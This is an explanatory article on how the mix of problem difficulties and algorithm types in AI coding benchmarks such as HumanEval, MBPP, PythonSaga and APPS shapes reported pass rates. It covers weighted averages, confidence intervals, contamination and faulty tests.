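# Difficulty Levels and Algorithm Types in AI Coding Benchmarks: How the Mix of Problems Shapes the Score

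## How the mix of problems enters a coding score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a scoring rule. AI companies and researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a model writes programs and to compare models. They usually report one score, the percentage of problems the model solved. The problems differ in difficulty and in the technique they require, and a benchmark's mix is the share of its problems in each difficulty band (easy, medium, hard) and for each technique. Some designers choose the mix carefully, while others take whatever problems a website offers. Either way, the same model would score differently on a different mix.

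### From a problem to a pass rate

HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, shows the usual procedure. The model receives the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. A script then runs the code in a sandbox, isolated so that faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and checks the output against tests that the prompt leaves out, 7.7 per problem on average. The problem counts as solved only if the code passes every test. Chen and colleagues run the code because comparing its text with a reference solution works badly. Many different programs do the same job, and the researchers found that wrong programs often resemble the reference solution more closely than right ones do.

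The share of problems a model solves is its pass rate. Since models generate text partly at random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a pass rate needs a stated number of attempts. Pass@1 is the expected share of problems solved with one attempt each. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts passes. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n for each problem (200 in their experiments), count the c attempts that pass, and average this quantity over all problems:

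pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the probability that k randomly picked attempts all fail. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

The choice of k changes how much each problem contributes to the score. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their model, Codex, solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Average pass@1 over these three is 36%. With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has about a 39% chance of solving the third, which raises the average to 80%. On the whole benchmark, Codex went from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with 100. Most developers now report pass@1, according to *PythonSaga* (2024), but the number of attempts used to estimate it still varies. The StarCoder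 team used 200 for open models and 20 for models it reached through a paid interface.

### Algorithm types

An algorithm type is the technique a problem mainly requires. Five come up again and again in coding benchmarks.

| Algorithm type | What the program does | Tiny example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Splits a problem into overlapping smaller ones, solves each once and stores the answers | Make 6 with the fewest coins of 1, 3 and 4: find the best answer for 1, then 2, and so on up to 6 (3 + 3) |
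| Greedy choice | Takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back | Fit the most meetings into one room: of those that still fit, always take the one that ends first |
| Graph search | Follows links from point to point in a network and remembers where it has been | Find the fewest moves out of a maze |
| Binary search | Halves a sorted range again and again | Find a number between 1 and 1,000 with ten yes-or-no questions |
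| Data structures | Stores data in a form that makes the needed operation fast | Check that brackets match: put each opening bracket on a stack and take one off at each closing bracket |

Problems that look alike can need different types of algorithm. To make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, a greedy program takes the 4 first and ends with three coins (4 + 1 + 1), when two would do (3 + 3). A model that has learned to make change greedily will therefore fail this problem, even though the greedy method works for US coins.

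The labels are partly a convention, since many problems combine techniques. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) sorts problems from the contest site Codeforces by the site's own tags. A problem with several tags goes in the first category that matches. A different rule would put some of the same problems in other categories and change the reported mix.

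### The score as a weighted average

Cross the difficulty bands with the algorithm types and the benchmark falls into cells, such as easy greedy problems or hard graph problems. Suppose cell i holds nᵢ of the benchmark's N problems and the model solves a fraction pᵢ of them. Add up the solved problems in all cells, divide by N, and the result is

overall score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …, where wᵢ = nᵢ / N.

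The overall score is the sum of each cell's share times its pass rate. The pass rates depend on the model, while the designer alone sets the shares.

An invented example with two cells, easy problems and hard problems, shows how much each cell's share of the benchmark can affect the score. Model A is very reliable on easy problems and weak on hard ones, while model B is somewhat less reliable on easy problems but solves more of the hard ones.

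| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved | 95% | 85% |
| Hard problems solved | 20% | 40% |
| Score with 80% easy, 20% hard | 80% | 76% |
| Score with 50% easy, 50% hard | 57.5% | 62.5% |

A leads by 4 points on the first benchmark and B leads by 5 on the second, though neither model has changed. If w is the share of easy problems, A's lead in points is 10w − 20(1 − w), which is zero at w = 2/3, where both models score 70%. A designer who makes more than two thirds of the problems easy therefore puts A ahead, probably without knowing it.

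The mix of problems also affects how fast a model appears to improve. If a new version of B solves 50% of the hard problems instead of 40%, its score rises by 2 points on the first benchmark and 5 on the second.

If one model is better than another in every cell, it scores higher under any mix, provided both models face the same problems. When the scores come from different benchmarks, the worse model can score higher. For example, a model that solves 90% of easy and 15% of hard problems is worse than A in both bands, yet it scores 75% on the first benchmark, while A scores 57.5% on the second. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates in a young and an old population, so they apply both sets of age-specific rates to one standard age profile.

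Such reversals occur in real data. *Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) tested nine open models on 2,707 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Yi-Coder came first overall and on the easy and medium problems, but Qwen2.5-Coder came first on the hard ones.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gave 15 language models 1,000-question tests on subjects other than coding, using four different subject mixes, two of them copied from well-known benchmarks. The average model's score varied by 3.4 points across the mixes in English and by 5.0 in Korean. In 29.5% of the model pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sport. Subject areas are a looser division than algorithm types, so the exact figures may not carry over to code, but the mix of problems affects a coding score through the same arithmetic.

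The mix also matters when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks into one ranking. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed a six-benchmark composite and found that randomly chosen weights changed the top model in 38% of trials, with 23 different models reaching first place at least once. Even nearly equal weights changed the top model in 12% of trials.

No mix is neutral, including an even split. The right mix depends on the target population, the wider set of programming tasks that the score is meant to represent. For a company whose programmers mostly do routine work, a mix with 80% easy problems may be accurate, and A may be the better purchase.

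### Empty, sparse and dominant cells

A benchmark's coverage describes which cells contain problems and whether each has enough of them to support a conclusion. Coverage can fail because a cell is empty or sparse, whereas a dominant cell is a fault of the weights.

A benchmark provides no evidence about a cell that contains no problems. The cell's share in the formula is zero, so the score would be the same whether the model could solve every problem of that kind or none. This limits what the score can show about a wider population of problems. Suppose a benchmark has only easy problems, a model solves 95% of them, and a fifth of the target population is hard and the rest is easy. The model's true pass rate on that population is between 76% (if it fails all the hard problems) and 96% (if it solves them all), and adding more easy problems to the benchmark would not narrow that range.

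A sparse cell has a few problems, so it does yield a pass rate, but an imprecise one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger unseen collection. For a pass rate p on n problems, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, is then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a pass rate of 85% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is 2.8 points and the interval runs from about 80% to 90%. At a pass rate of 50%, 100 problems leave a margin of 10 points either way, and 15 problems leave a margin of 25. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

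If the 80/20 benchmark has 100 problems, the invented models A and B solve 4 and 8 of the 20 hard ones. B's lead on hard problems is 20 points, but its standard error is 14 points, so chance alone could produce it. A's overall lead is 4 points, with a standard error of 5.9. Miller recommends comparing the models problem by problem, because the same problems tend to be hard for both and much of the chance variation then cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of A's lead falls to 4.1, which is still too large to tell which model is better overall.

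The formula breaks down in very small cells. Jha and Jha have 15 problems in each cell, and in their main test GPT-4o solved none of the hard dynamic programming ones. With p = 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that 15 failures prove the model can never succeed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the standard interval on simulated results with known pass rates and found it generally too narrow for small sets. With 100 problems, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. For 0 out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 20%. They also recommend analysing each sub-task separately, because a large total does not make its small parts precise. The standard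 error for all 315 of Jha and Jha's problems together is below 3 points, but for a single cell it can be 13.

A narrow confidence interval does not protect against a wrong mix of problems, either. The formula assumes a random draw from the target population, and benchmark designers rarely make one. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tests the effect on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, by dividing it into 35 cells by subject and difficulty level. When each sample drew from only 12 of the cells, so that the mix changed from one sample to the next, the standard 95% interval contained the score for the full pool only 58% of the time, compared with 99% when the mix was held fixed. The evidence comes from one small model on mathematics, but the reasoning is not specific to mathematics.

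A dominant cell has a large enough share of the problems to determine the total. On the 80/20 benchmark, a model that solves every easy problem and no hard one scores 80%, the same as A. HumanEval is close to this case, since its problems are mostly easy and draw on a few concepts. Arefin's LeetCode collection has 1,368 medium problems, 715 easy and 624 hard, so medium problems make up half the weight. Problems on arrays and strings likewise outweigh those on graphs and heaps (a heap is a data structure that keeps the smallest or largest item at hand). A dominant cell is harmless if the target population has the same mix of problems, but it misleads people who read the total as a measure of programming ability in general.

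### Which problems separate models

Even a cell with many problems may contribute nothing to a comparison. A problem that every model solves, or that none solves, adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't affect the difference between them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, counted such problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks from public software projects. The ten best entries on its leaderboard all solved 285 of the tasks and all failed 51, which left 164 to tell them apart. Across all 134 entries, 94% of the tasks were solved by some and failed by others. Whether a problem is informative therefore depends on which models are being compared, and a benchmark can stop distinguishing the best models while it still ranks weaker ones. In the extreme case, called saturation, the best models solve nearly everything solvable and their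 scores bunch together.

Between "everyone" and "no one" there are degrees. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind standardised tests such as the SAT, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β. In the simplest version, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to coding agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools), the probability of success is

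p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, its chance of solving the problem, p, is 50%. The rate at which p rises with ability is p(1 − p). Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that this is also the amount of information one result gives about ability. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, drops to 0.09 at 90% or 10%, and is about 0.01 at 99%. One problem that the model solves about half the time therefore gives about as much information as 25 problems that it solves 99% of the time.

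The standard error contains the same p(1 − p), so results are also noisiest at a 50% pass rate. But a small difference in ability moves the pass rate most there, which more than makes up for the noise.

Ndzomga tested the idea on eight agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. On seven of them, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order, averaged 0.91, compared with 0.82 for random subsets of the same size. Using only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of 0.64, since nearly all agents failed them. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had four of its 65 tasks in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

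Keeping only problems of medium difficulty drastically changes a benchmark's mix. The resulting set is suitable for ranking models, but the raw percentage no longer estimates performance on the target population, and Ndzomga advises against reporting it. Problems that no model can solve today can also be useful later for measuring the abilities of stronger models.

### Contamination and faulty tests

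Contamination and faulty tests also distort scores and are easy to confuse with a bad mix of problems. They make the pass rates within cells wrong, so reweighting cannot correct the score, whereas a bad mix affects only the weights.

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its pass rate overstates how well it would do on new problems. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because Codex had been trained on public code from GitHub, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems. One way to check for contamination is to compare results on old and recent problems, since solutions to older ones have had more time to spread. Liu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified and found no detectable link between a task's age and how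 often the top ten entries solved it. This is at best weak evidence against contamination, since a model that had seen both old and new tasks would produce the same result.

Faulty tests can pass wrong programs by checking too little, or fail correct ones by requiring details that the problem statement never mentions. Liu and colleagues cite an automated audit that found quality problems in over a quarter of tasks. Filtering those tasks out raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking.

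The defects can also affect one another. If the faulty tasks are mostly in the hard band, removing them also makes the benchmark easier, so part of the rise in scores comes from the new mix. An even mix does not prevent contamination. Jha and Jha balanced their problems exactly across cells, but they state that the problems are older than the training data of both models they tested.

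## HumanEval and MBPP: easy problems on a few concepts

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came out a month apart in the summer of 2021, and for the next few years most claims about how well language models write Python were based on them. Two research teams later audited both benchmarks and found that they covered few concepts and that most of their problems were easy. Each team then assembled new problems, and models scored much lower on them. The audits describe the mix of problems convincingly, but their conclusion that the old scores were too high is harder to defend, because the new problems differ from the old ones in more than the concepts they cover.

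### The two benchmarks and their role

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems to test language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, and they compare some of them to simple software interview questions. The three problems in the pass@k example above show the range. In the easiest, the program adds 1 to every number in a list, and in the next it sums the odd numbers in even positions. Each of these needs only one line of Python. In the hardest, the program decodes a string in which each group of three letters has been rotated by one place.

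MBPP is larger and its problems are just as short. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python to write 974 problems that a beginner could solve. Each has a description (usually one sentence), a reference solution and three tests. Half the solutions have five lines or fewer. The prompt includes the tests, whereas HumanEval's prompts leave them out. The largest model they tried solved 59.6% of the problems in at least one of 80 attempts. That score is not comparable with Codex's 28.8%, which allows only one attempt.

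Austin and colleagues also tagged 100 random problems by subject: 58% were mathematical, 43% involved lists, 19% strings, 9% integer sequences and 2% other data structures. A problem could have several tags. They deliberately kept the problem descriptions literal. Models did badly on programming-contest problems at the time, and Austin and colleagues conjectured that this was because contest wording hides the algorithm a solver needs.

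A score "on MBPP" can refer to several sets of problems. Austin and colleagues tested on 500 of the 974 problems and set others aside for examples and training. They also produced a 426-problem version by correcting or removing unclear problems, such as a request to count "the number of squares in a rectangle". On the 100 problems they compared in both versions, the corrections alone raised the share solved from 63% to 79%. Later papers use other selections, with 257 problems in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) and 399 in *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026).

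The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) called HumanEval the "de facto standard" for measuring code generation, though by then both HumanEval and MBPP were close to saturation. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the best models now score 95% or more on each, and most of the remaining errors come from defects in the data. A model at 95% fails eight HumanEval problems, and a two-point gap between leading models is a difference of about three problems. Researchers still use both sets for smaller models, though often with reservations. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* notes that they are relatively easy by 2025 standards, and *Stable-DiffCoder* adds a harder set of Python problems, MHPP, to separate strong models.

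### What five annotators found

For the audit in *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh recruited five postgraduate computer science students, each with at least three years of experience in Python and competitive programming. The students labelled all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 164 from MBPP. For each problem, they picked the concept most important for solving it from a list of 38. The team drew these concepts from three coding platforms and sorted them into basic, intermediate and advanced. Separately, the students rated each problem easy, medium or hard.

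| Share of problems | HumanEval | MBPP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Five most common concepts | 72.1% | 77.3% |
| All intermediate concepts | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All advanced concepts | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Rated easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Rated medium | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rated hard | 0.6% | 0% |

The five common concepts are mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and Python's built-in functions. Fourteen concepts never appeared, including trees, graphs, linked lists, backtracking (building a solution step by step and undoing steps that fail) and object-oriented programming (organising a program into classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it).

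Dynamic programming, greedy choice and graphs are all advanced concepts. Of the 820 labels the five students assigned to HumanEval problems, 9 (1.1%) were for advanced concepts, an average of fewer than two problems per student. HumanEval therefore barely tests three of the five algorithm types introduced earlier. It also has only one problem in the hard band, so a model that can't solve hard problems loses 0.6 points.

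The difficulty labels are majority votes by five students. On HumanEval, all five agreed on 39% of the problems and four agreed on another 29.2%, so at most three agreed on nearly a third. Agreement was higher on MBPP, where all five agreed on 40.2% and four on 42.1%. The students were strong programmers, and a less experienced group might have rated fewer problems easy. But so many problems were rated easy that easy problems would still dominate even if many of the disputed labels changed.

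A different weakness of the concept labels is that they may undercount advanced concepts, because the instructions encouraged the students to use brute force wherever they thought it appropriate. For the coin problem in the table of algorithm types, a programmer who tries every combination of coins needs only loops and conditions and might label the problem "control flow", while an efficient solution uses dynamic programming. If a problem's tests use only small inputs, though, a model can also pass by brute force, and the label then describes what the benchmark requires.

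The MBPP result also depends on which problems were sampled. If the full set has five problems on some concept, a random sample of 164 of the 974 problems will miss all five about 40% of the time. Some of the 14 "absent" concepts may therefore appear in a few MBPP problems. The broad result is safer because the tags that Austin and colleagues assigned in 2021 show a similar pattern, in which mathematics and lists are by far the most common and other data structures make up 2%.

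### A replacement with equal shares

PythonSaga then introduces a benchmark of the same name, with five problems for every concept: one easy, two medium and two hard. That makes 20% easy, 40% medium and 40% hard, compared with HumanEval's 85%, 15% and 1%. The problems come from GeeksforGeeks and LeetCode, as do their difficulty labels.

The paper lists 38 concepts, but a total of 185 problems at five per concept implies 37. The paper also says the 14 absent concepts are 37.8% of the list, which is correct only if the list has 37. One concept was probably dropped.

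GPT-4 came first with a pass@1 of 12.4%, followed by GPT-3.5 with 7.2%. The best open model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, scored 4.1%. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-4 reached 33.1%. These results are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, so they show how the change of benchmark affected scores at the time, not what AI can do now.

PythonSaga covers concepts much more broadly than HumanEval because it gives each one an equal share of its problems. However, each concept has only five problems, one easy and two in each of the other difficulty bands. No model solved any problem on six of the concepts, including recursion, hashing and maximum flow (moving as much as possible through a network whose links have limited capacity). For a result of 0 out of 5, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%. The results can therefore show that models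 struggled across a wide range of concepts, but five problems per concept are too few to tell which were hardest.

### A comparison with real code

PythonSaga's target of equal shares is a design choice, not an estimate of how often programmers use each of the 37 concepts. In *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units*, Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues (2026) instead based their target on existing software. A "knowledge unit" is a group of related things that a programming language lets people do. The concurrency unit, for example, covers the ways to make a Python program do several things at once.

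The team asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to list Python's knowledge units, kept prompting until the answers repeated, and checked the result against the topics of Python certification exams. This gave 20 language concepts. The same model then counted each concept in the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP and in 7,573 files from 30 public Python projects. For example, a file that starts one thread, defines two asynchronous functions and submits one task to a pool of workers adds four to the concurrency count. The automatic detector was 93% accurate when measured against labels that two of the researchers assigned by hand.

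| Share of all concept uses | HumanEval | MBPP | Real projects (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators (such as + and <) | 40.2% | 36.9% | 29.1% |
| Variables | 26.3% | 26.4% | 21.9% |
| Conditions | 13.6% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Loops | 8.1% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Functions | 4.0% | 18.1% | 10.7% |
| Object-oriented programming | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Exception handling (dealing with errors) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 4.0% |
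| Nine other missing concepts together | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

Both benchmarks lack the same ten of the 20 concepts, including object-oriented programming, file handling, networking, databases and concurrency. Together, these ten make up only about 13% of concept uses in real projects, and object-oriented programming accounts for most of that.

Some of the smaller differences may come from the method. HumanEval's share for functions is probably low because its prompts supply the line that defines the function, so the reference solutions contain only the code after it, while MBPP's solutions include that line. The shares of rare concepts are also rough, as expected from a detector that makes mistakes. For example, the paper reports generators (functions that produce values one at a time) as 0.14% of real code in one place and 0.05% in another.

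Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues also report that the benchmarks concentrate their concepts in few tasks. They use the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every task or file has the same number of uses, to 1, when one has them all. For exception handling, the index is 0.32 across the files of real projects and above 0.85 across the tasks of each benchmark. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a source file is usually far longer than a five-line function and so has room for more concepts. The index would differ even if both came from the same program.

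The choice of projects also limits the target. The 30 projects are established public repositories, and the team removed concepts tied to outside libraries such as pandas, which is widely used for data analysis. A company whose programmers mainly write data analysis scripts would need a different target.

To sum up the mismatch in one number, the team used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. Call the shares in real code pᵢ and the shares in the benchmark qᵢ, and let mᵢ be the average of the two for each concept. Then

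distance = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the two sets have no concept in common. Suppose real code uses concept A 80% of the time and concept B 20% of the time, while a benchmark uses only A. The averages are 90% and 10%. The first sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.064, and the second is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152. The distance is the square root of their average, √0.108, or 0.33.

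HumanEval's distance from real code is 0.335, about the same as in this example, and MBPP's is 0.319. A concept missing from the benchmark adds half its share of real code to the quantity under the root. By that rule, the ten missing concepts account for more than half of that quantity for HumanEval, and most of the rest comes from exception handling, functions and data structures.

### How the added tasks lowered the scores

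The team then generated 440 new tasks covering the ten missing concepts and exception handling, with an average of 40 tasks per concept. For each task, the team gave GPT-4o-mini a real source file that used the concept heavily, and the model wrote a description, a solution and at least five tests. Software checked that the solution used the concept, ran without errors and passed the tests. GPT-4o judged whether the solution matched the description, and two of the researchers reviewed 110 of the tasks by hand.

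Adding the new tasks reduced HumanEval's distance from real code from 0.335 to 0.118 and MBPP's from 0.319 to 0.122. The pass rates of all seven tested models also fell. On the enlarged HumanEval, the relative drops ranged from 12.54% to 44.82% across results with one, three and five attempts. GPT-4o-mini's pass@1, for example, fell from 89% to 63%, a relative drop of 29.69%. On the enlarged MBPP, the relative drops were much smaller, at about 4% to 16%.

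The same kind of new task lowered one benchmark's scores about three times as much as the other's because it received a different weight. If new tasks make up a share s of the enlarged benchmark, the weighted-average formula gives

relative drop = s × (1 − new pass rate / old pass rate)

GPT-4o-mini solved 46% of the new tasks, so the second factor is about 48%. The designers could have produced any drop from nearly zero to nearly 48% by changing how many tasks they added, so the headline range depends on that choice as much as on the models.

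The paper states that all 440 new tasks were added to both benchmarks. That would bring HumanEval to 604 tasks and MBPP to 1,414, and make s, the share of new tasks, 73% and 31%. The published scores don't fit those shares. With 440 new tasks, GPT-4o-mini would have scored 58% on the enlarged HumanEval, but the paper reports 63%. Estimating s from the scores of all seven models gives about 61% for HumanEval and 22% for MBPP, or 250 to 290 new tasks in each. The models' pass rates on the new tasks also differ between the two comparisons (Gemma3 solved 59% in one and 53% in the other), so the two benchmarks may have received different selections.

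The 11 concepts make up 17% of real code. Both shares are higher than that, and HumanEval's is more than three times as high. The new tasks can have more weight in the score than their concepts have in real code because the distance counts every use of every concept, while the score counts whole tasks. A task about exceptions also contains variables, operators and loops, so a set can match the mix of concepts in real code even if most of its tasks are about the 11 concepts. In the enlarged HumanEval, those concepts make up only 18% of all uses. But a model that mishandles the exception in a task about exceptions fails the whole task. The table shows how different weights would change the scores of three of the models.

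| Weight of the new tasks | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (HumanEval alone) | 89% | 80% | 69% |
| 17% (the 11 concepts' share of real code) | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| About 61% (implied by the published scores) | 63% | 67% | 38% |
| 73% (if all 440 tasks were included) | 58% | 65% | 31% |

At a weight of 17%, GPT-4o-mini loses 7 points instead of 26. It leads until the new tasks have about 41% of the weight, and Gemma3 leads beyond that.

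A weight of 17% isn't necessarily right, either. Exception handling makes up 4% of concept uses in real projects, but it is spread over many files, and a change to one of those files may fail if the programmer gets the exception handling wrong. The share of real tasks that depend on a concept could therefore be much higher than the concept's share of uses, but the study didn't measure it.

### Were the old scores too high?

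Both teams conclude that HumanEval and MBPP overstate what models can do, though the PythonSaga team is more cautious than Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues. A score of 89% on HumanEval correctly describes performance on HumanEval, so it can only be too high as an estimate of performance on some wider set of problems. Showing that missing concepts caused the overestimate would require new problems that differ from the old ones only in their concepts, and neither team had such problems.

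Difficulty changed along with the concepts. PythonSaga has far more medium and hard problems by design, and Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues generated their tasks by prompting for medium to hard problems with at least six to eight sub-goals each. They leave the effect of difficulty to future work.

The change in difficulty shares can't explain the whole drop on PythonSaga. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) found that GPT-4 solved 135 HumanEval problems, or 82.3%. At most 25 of those were medium or hard, so GPT-4 must have solved at least 110 of the 139 easy ones, or 79%. At that rate it would solve 29 of PythonSaga's 37 easy problems and score about 16% even if it failed all the others, but it scored 12.4%. PythonSaga's easy problems must therefore be harder than HumanEval's. One likely reason is that five postgraduates rated HumanEval's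 problems, while the websites rated PythonSaga's.

The results on basic concepts also suggest that coverage isn't the main cause. These concepts make up about 78% of HumanEval, so it already covered them, yet GPT-4 solved only 42.3% of PythonSaga's problems on them, even with 20 attempts at each. It did slightly better on intermediate concepts, at 46.6%. No model solved any of the problems on basic data structures, one of the five concepts that dominate the old benchmarks.

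The wording of the problems may also have lowered scores. PythonSaga rewrote every problem as an everyday story, partly to make it harder for models to match familiar patterns. For example, a request for the longest stretch of a string without repeated characters became a question about a row of cars at a car show with no two of the same brand. The results cover only the rewritten versions, so they can't show how much the rewriting affected scores.

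Other experiments give conflicting evidence about the likely effect. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all of HumanEval in a wordier and in a more concise style without changing the tasks. The scores of models trained to follow instructions fell by 3.4% and 4.0% on average, respectively, while models without that training gained slightly. Scores fell by 50.2% on new problems with unusual, story-like descriptions, but there the tasks had changed too. In *StoryCoder*, by contrast, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) found that turning problems into stories raised pass@10 by 18.7% on average across 11 models. Their stories gave more help than PythonSaga's, because the model that wrote each one first chose a type of algorithm for the problem and built the story around it. Half the attempts also included the original problem. So a story can raise or lower scores, depending on how clearly it shows the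 problem's structure.

Unclear or faulty tasks also lower scores, as shown by the rise from 63% to 79% on the corrected MBPP problems. The sample problem printed in the PythonSaga paper is to decide whether a number of toys can be divided equally among children without giving each child one toy or giving one child all of them. The prompt includes an instruction to take the number from the user, although the function already receives it as an argument. For two toys, the expected answer in the test is "No, it is possible", but the reference solution returns "No, it is not possible". If the same error is in the benchmark itself, a correct program will fail the test.

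The machine-written tasks have similar defects. In the printed example for concurrency, the function's first line declares that it returns a list of numbers, but the solution returns their sum. The example for exception handling asks for a program that reads integers from a string, but its test is about product prices and belongs to a different task, which may be a slip in preparing the figure. GPT-4o-mini's results are stronger evidence of defects. It wrote the tasks and their solutions, but solved only 46% of them when given only the descriptions, and only 55% with five attempts. Many of the descriptions probably leave out something that the tests require.

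The scores for single concepts look odd too. On generators, six of the seven models scored 82% or 83%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored zero. Yet it had the best result on decorators, which modify functions and are at least as advanced. A mismatch between the model's output and what the tests require would explain this better than a complete inability to write generators.

The team could have added a simple control by using the same method to generate tasks for concepts that HumanEval already covers well, such as loops or conditions. If scores fell on those tasks too, the method would be the cause, and any further drop on the missing concepts would measure the effect of coverage.

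There is better evidence that the old scores were too high for reasons unrelated to the mix of problems. One reason is weak tests. HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, has 764 tests per problem on average, about 80 times as many as the original, and catches wrong programs that used to pass. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, the model Magicoder's score fell from 76.8% to 70.7% on the same problems.

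Contamination is another problem with HumanEval. Xia and colleagues made small changes to 100 of its problems, such as inverting a requirement, while keeping the difficulty roughly the same. Across 51 models, scores were 24.0% lower on the changed problems than on the 100 originals, which suggests that the models partly remembered the originals. Comparing the changed problems with all of HumanEval hid most of this effect, showing a drop of only 5.0%, because the 100 originals are easier than the remaining 64.

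### Equal shares and usage shares

The two audits also differ in the mix of problems they propose instead. PythonSaga gives each of its 37 concepts equal weight (2.7%), so maximum flow counts as much as writing functions. This works well for comparing concepts, because rare ones get as many problems as common ones. The total score is harder to interpret, because it estimates performance on tasks in which all concepts are equally common, and few programmers face such a mix.

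Shares taken from real code give the total a clearer meaning, but they leave almost no room for rare concepts. Closures, which are functions that remember values from the place where a program created them, make up 0.05% of concept uses in the 30 projects. A benchmark that assigned its tasks in that proportion would have one problem on closures in every 2,000. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues avoided this by adding about 40 tasks for each concept, whether it was as common as object-oriented programming or as rare as closures. Their enlarged benchmarks therefore resemble real code in the concepts that the solutions use, while the new tasks themselves follow PythonSaga's principle of equal shares. (How a designer should choose between such targets is a question for the later section on building a problem set.)

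The targets describe different properties of a problem. PythonSaga's list includes dynamic programming, greedy choice and graphs alongside features of Python. The 20 knowledge units are all features of the language, so a program that finds the shortest route through a network is classified only by its loops, conditions, variables and data structures. A benchmark could match real code perfectly on the Jensen-Shannon distance and still contain no graph problem.

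## APPS and LeetCode collections: difficulty labels taken from the source

HumanEval and MBPP are fairly small because people wrote every problem for them. Designers who want thousands of problems usually take them from websites where programmers practise or compete. These sites publish problems to teach people, run contests or prepare users for job interviews, so nobody chose the mix of problems to measure language models. Benchmarks built from these sites also keep their difficulty labels, such as "medium", which can mean different things on different sites.

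### APPS: seven websites, three bands

For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from seven sites, including Codeforces, LeetCode and Kattis. Each site had its own difficulty scale, so the team sorted the problems into three new bands. A programmer with a year or two of experience should be able to solve the introductory problems without complicated algorithms. Interview problems may need trees or graphs, and competition problems are at the level of advanced school and university contests. The team put Kattis problems rated below 3 in the introductory band, those rated 3 to 5 in the interview band and those rated higher in the competition band.

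| Band | All problems | Training half | Test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 3,639 | 2,639 (53%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Interview | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Competition | 1,361 | 361 (7%) | 1,000 (20%) |

The websites limited how many problems were available at each difficulty level, but the team decided how to split them between the training and test halves. It put almost three quarters of the scarce competition problems in the test half, making it much harder than the training half. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4, using a prompting method called CodeChain, had pass rates of 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems. Those rates average 51.9% when weighted by the test half's mix of problems and 61.2% when weighted by the training half's.

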